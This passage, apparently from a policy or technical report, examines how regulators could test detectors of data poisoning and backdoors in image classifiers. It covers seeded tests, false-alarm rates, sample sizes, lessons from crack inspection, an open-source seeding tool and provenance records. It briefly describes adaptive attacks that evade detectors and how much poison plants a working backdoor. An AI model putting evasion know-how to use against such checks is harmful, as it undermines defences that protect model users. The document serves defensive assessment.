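Adaptive attacks can also change how detection methods rank. Dey and Islam compared several ways of finding wrong labels, and the type that did best against ordinary FLIP was the first to fail when the attacker knew the defence.

The pass mark includes attack success because a good detection score does not guarantee a safe model. Dey and Islam compared their own method with Confident Learning, an established way of finding wrong labels. Confident Learning had the better detection score on two of four pairs of classes, but on dogs and cats the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after retraining as it did with their method. The limit on attack success has to be set relative to an unpoisoned network, because the rate of ordinary mistakes differs between classes. A network trained on clean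 labels classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of trucks with the trigger as deer. With a fixed limit of 5%, a detector that removed all the poison could still fail on dogs and cats.

The last item, on repeating the test, matters because a few hundred new examples can be enough to create a backdoor. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard has a clause headed "Life cycle triggers", which may cover repeat testing, but the free sample includes only the heading.

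### False alarms in a dataset of 50,000

Even an excellent detector produces a list that consists mostly of clean examples. Suppose that a dataset has 50,000 examples, of which 150 are poisoned, and that the detector has a detection rate of 99.5% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It then flags

150 × 0.995 ≈ 149 poisoned examples and 49,850 × 0.02 = 997 clean ones.

Of the 1,146 flagged examples, 13% are poisoned. If nobody has tampered with the dataset, the same detector flags 2% of the 50,000 examples, or 1,000.

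The developer could not tell these two cases apart by the length of the list. The difference of 146 examples equals a change of only 0.3 percentage points in the false-positive rate, and that rate is rarely known so precisely. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, SCR's false-positive rate ranged from 0.6% to 5.9%, depending on the attack. The developer would therefore have to look at the listed examples. Reviewing 1,146 pictures at 30 seconds each would take less than ten hours, but reviewers would probably miss most clean-label poison.

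The 99.5% and 2% figures are close to SCR's averages on CIFAR-10, but SCR would not necessarily flag 1,000 images in a clean dataset, because it searches only the classes that look suspicious. Yang and colleagues found no suspicious classes in the unpoisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so SCR removed nothing. With such a detector, any flag is a reason to investigate. But when they switched off the class check in their tests on poisoned data, the false-positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. Because a detector like this can produce many false alarms if it wrongly selects even a few classes, the draft requires controls on the developer's own dataset.

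A control dataset with no added poison may already contain a real backdoor, so the assessor should not automatically count anything the detector flags in it as a false alarm.

### How many seeded tests are enough

A detector that passes one seeded test may have been lucky. Let q be its *pass rate* for a family of attacks, meaning the share of such attacks on which it would meet the pass mark. The probability of passing n independent tests in a row is qⁿ. To support a claim that q is at least some value q₀ with 95% confidence, the assessor needs enough tests that a detector with a pass rate of exactly q₀ would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

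q₀ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log q₀.

For a pass rate of 90%, this gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 tests. The table also shows how many tests the assessor needs if the plan allows one failure, and how likely a detector with a true pass rate of 99.5% is to pass every test.

| Pass rate supported, with 95% confidence | Tests with no failures | Tests with one failure allowed | Chance that a 99.5% detector has no failures |
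|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 86% |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 74% |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 22% |

These results hold only for the kinds of attack tested. If all 29 tests used coloured squares as triggers, the results don't show whether the method would detect Narcissus or label-only attacks. The assessor also has to draw the attacks at random from a defined range of triggers, target classes and amounts of poison, because the calculation depends on random sampling from that range.

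Each test needs a new attack and a newly trained network, because the tests have to be independent. If one run has 150 planted images, they count as one test because they share a trigger, a target class and a trained network, and some detectors find nearly all the poison in one run and none in the next. Running the detector again on the same seeded copy would show how much its results vary, but would not test it against new attacks.

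The assessor also has to count failed attempts. A detector with a true pass rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing 29 tests in a row. If the developer could repeat the series ten times and submit only the best attempt, the chance would rise to 38%. Testing several families of attack raises a similar problem. With five families and 95% confidence for each, the chance that at least one of the five claims is wrong could be as high as 23%. Using 99% confidence for each family would bring this below 5%, but would require 44 tests per family instead of 29.

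The same formula applies to unpoisoned control datasets. SCR raised no alarm on the three tested, but that result supports only the claim that it would raise no alarm on at least 37% of clean datasets.

### Lessons from crack inspection

Engineers have used similar tests for decades in non-destructive inspection, which looks for cracks in aircraft and spacecraft parts without damaging them, for example with ultrasound or electric currents. To measure how well a method works, they give inspectors specimens with known cracks and count how many the inspectors find. NASA requires methods for inspecting critical metal parts in crewed spacecraft to have a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence, according to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021). One accepted way to show this is to test at least 29 specimens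 with cracks of a chosen size. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, a chapter of an online handbook on designing damage-tolerant structures, calls this the "29 out of 29" method.

Several rules from this field would also suit seeded tests:

- An inspector who declares every part cracked will find every crack, so Koshti and colleagues also require a limit on false alarms. Their examples use 1% with 95% confidence.
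- According to AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, an inspector who misses one of 29 cracks cannot inspect the same specimens again to reach a sample of 58. The extra specimens must contain different cracks.
- The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which is guidance and not a requirement, does not allow a trial that uses only the best inspector. For a poisoning detector, this would mean testing with several random seeds and not only the most favourable one.
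- AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations* warns that machined notches are poor substitutes for real fatigue cracks in some inspections. A white square in the corner of a picture may be an equally poor substitute for a real attacker's trigger.

The number of poisoned examples in a dataset is like the size of a crack in an inspection trial. The Department of Defense says the purpose of such a trial is to find the largest crack that the inspection can miss, not the smallest it can find. In a seeded test, the assessor would look for the largest number of poisoned examples that the detector misses and compare it with the smallest number that plants a working backdoor. A detector that can miss 100 poisoned images does not protect the model if 30 are enough for the attack.

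To find these two numbers, the assessor must test several amounts. AFGROW objects to the "29 out of 29" method partly because it covers only one crack size, so it can't show how detection changes with size. When each result is either a hit or a miss, the Department of Defense recommends testing at least 60 cracks of different sizes and three times as many uncracked places.

But the comparison with cracks is limited. Inspectors normally assume that larger cracks are easier to find, although the standards organisation ASTM points out that detecting one size with a given probability does not guarantee finding a larger flaw. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) found a similar pattern in tests that inspect finished models, where more poison made a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. This pattern can fail for methods that search the dataset. Activation clustering, for example,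 failed completely on CIFAR-10 when the poisoning rate rose from 5% to 10%. The assessor therefore has to test large amounts of poison as well as small ones.

The number of poisoned examples is also a poor measure of danger across different attacks, since 25 pictures were enough for Narcissus while simpler attacks may need hundreds, so the assessor would need separate results for each trigger type. Seeded tests also have a limitation that crack-inspection trials don't, because cracks aren't designed to evade inspection and a trial can sample the ones that occur in practice. Someone can invent a new attack after reading about the detector, and a seeded test cannot include it.

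### A tool that already plants poison

Tamang has published aegis-scan, an open-source program that does much of what a seeded test requires. It adds poisoned images to a dataset, trains a network, runs two detectors (spectral signatures and activation clustering), and scores the results. The detectors have no access to the list of planted images, which the program uses only for scoring. The program can also run controls without poison, and Tamang records the exact version of the code behind the results. That version changes a standard calculation that kept running out of memory on CIFAR-10, and an auditor would need details like this to repeat a test.

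As tested in the published experiments, aegis-scan would not meet the draft requirement. Tamang tested only one trigger, a white square, always with the same target class, and did not test an adaptive attack. He also did not retrain the network on the filtered data, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would have survived. Each setting had five runs. Even if these had been five independent attacks and a detector had passed them all, that would only support a claim that its pass rate is at least 55%. These are gaps in the experiments more than in the method, and a developer could test other attacks and add more runs.

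Lukas and Kerschbaum propose a more formal test, in which an attacker who poisons the data competes with a defender under fixed rules. The defender may filter the data, repair the trained model and change how it runs, and the test then measures clean accuracy and attack success. Because this tests the defender's whole process, it suits a company that relies on several defences, but it would not show an auditor how well the dataset search worked by itself.

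### Objections to mandatory detection

Attackers could use a published test to learn what to evade. The Department of Defense faces a related problem because inspectors do better on specimens they know than on real parts. It asks contractors to keep the specimens unfamiliar to inspectors and allows at most a small practice set. A regulator could likewise publish the rules and the families of attack but keep the actual triggers secret and change them regularly. This would stop developers from tuning a detector to the test, but it would do less against attackers, who can already read the papers that describe the detectors. Letting developers choose different detectors and including adaptive attacks in every test would protect better against them, although a strong attacker may still find something that the assessor missed.

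Removing flagged data could delete rare cases that matter for safety, such as traffic signs at night. The draft requires developers to review flagged examples, not to delete them, but they will sometimes be unable to tell whether an example is poisoned. They could then replace the doubtful pictures with similar ones from a source they trust. They should also measure accuracy separately for each class and for known rare conditions, because a loss in one of these may barely change the overall figure. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues got an overall accuracy of 74.8% after filtering with SCR and 74.6% after removing exactly the poisoned examples, but accuracy on the target class was 86.3% after filtering and 89.9% after exact removal.

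The amount of deleted data also depends heavily on the detector. On FLIP with trucks and deer, SPECTRE removed 20% of every class, while a method by Dey and Islam removed 6% and left the model more accurate and less vulnerable. A limit on false positives would discourage developers from passing the test simply by deleting a lot of data.

The computing time needed for testing is a serious objection to requiring it for large models. Confusion training took up to 150 minutes per run on CIFAR-10, so 29 tests would take about three days on one machine, and tests for five families of attack would take about fifteen. For a stop-sign classifier or an X-ray system, that is probably a small part of the development cost. Supporting a pass rate of 99% would take a month for each family, not counting retraining. For a large language model, 29 training runs on the full corpus are not feasible, and no detector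 has yet been shown to find poison in a pretraining corpus. A requirement that applied to these models today would mostly produce paperwork. It makes more sense to start with classifiers and perhaps fine-tuning datasets, where the tests are practical.

Detection methods also change quickly, and a standard could soon require an outdated one. A seeded test avoids part of this problem because it sets the required result and lets the developer choose the method. The assessor can also use the same test on the alternative measures that CEN-CENELEC's draft allows when a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided those measures also search or filter data. The list of attacks still goes out of date, so someone has to maintain it. Each result should also carry a date, since a pass from 2021 would have meant little after the adaptive attacks of 2022.

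### Provenance and access control

Detectors work best alongside measures that make poisoning harder. Lukas and Kerschbaum note that, before training, developers can control how they collect data and have trusted people curate it. They add that some sources deserve more trust because they restrict who can post. Such measures do not depend on the trigger or on how the poison affects a network, so they can help against attacks that no detector finds. Access control also protects the test, since an intruder who can change the trusted set or read the list of planted examples could make its result meaningless.

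Records of where data came from can also make a detector's output much more useful. Suppose that all 150 poisoned images in the dataset with 1,146 flagged examples came from one supplier, who provided 1,000 images. The detector flags 149 poisoned and 17 clean images from that supplier, or 16.6% of its images, compared with 2% for everyone else. Although 87% of all the flagged images are false alarms, an auditor could identify the source of the attack by comparing suppliers' flag rates.

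An attacker could avoid this by spreading the poison over many accounts. A high rate can also have an innocent cause, because a supplier's night-time photographs might look just as unusual. The developer would still know which 1,000 images to examine first and whom to ask about them. If the records don't settle the question, the developer can train without that supplier's images and check whether the model still works in the conditions those images covered.
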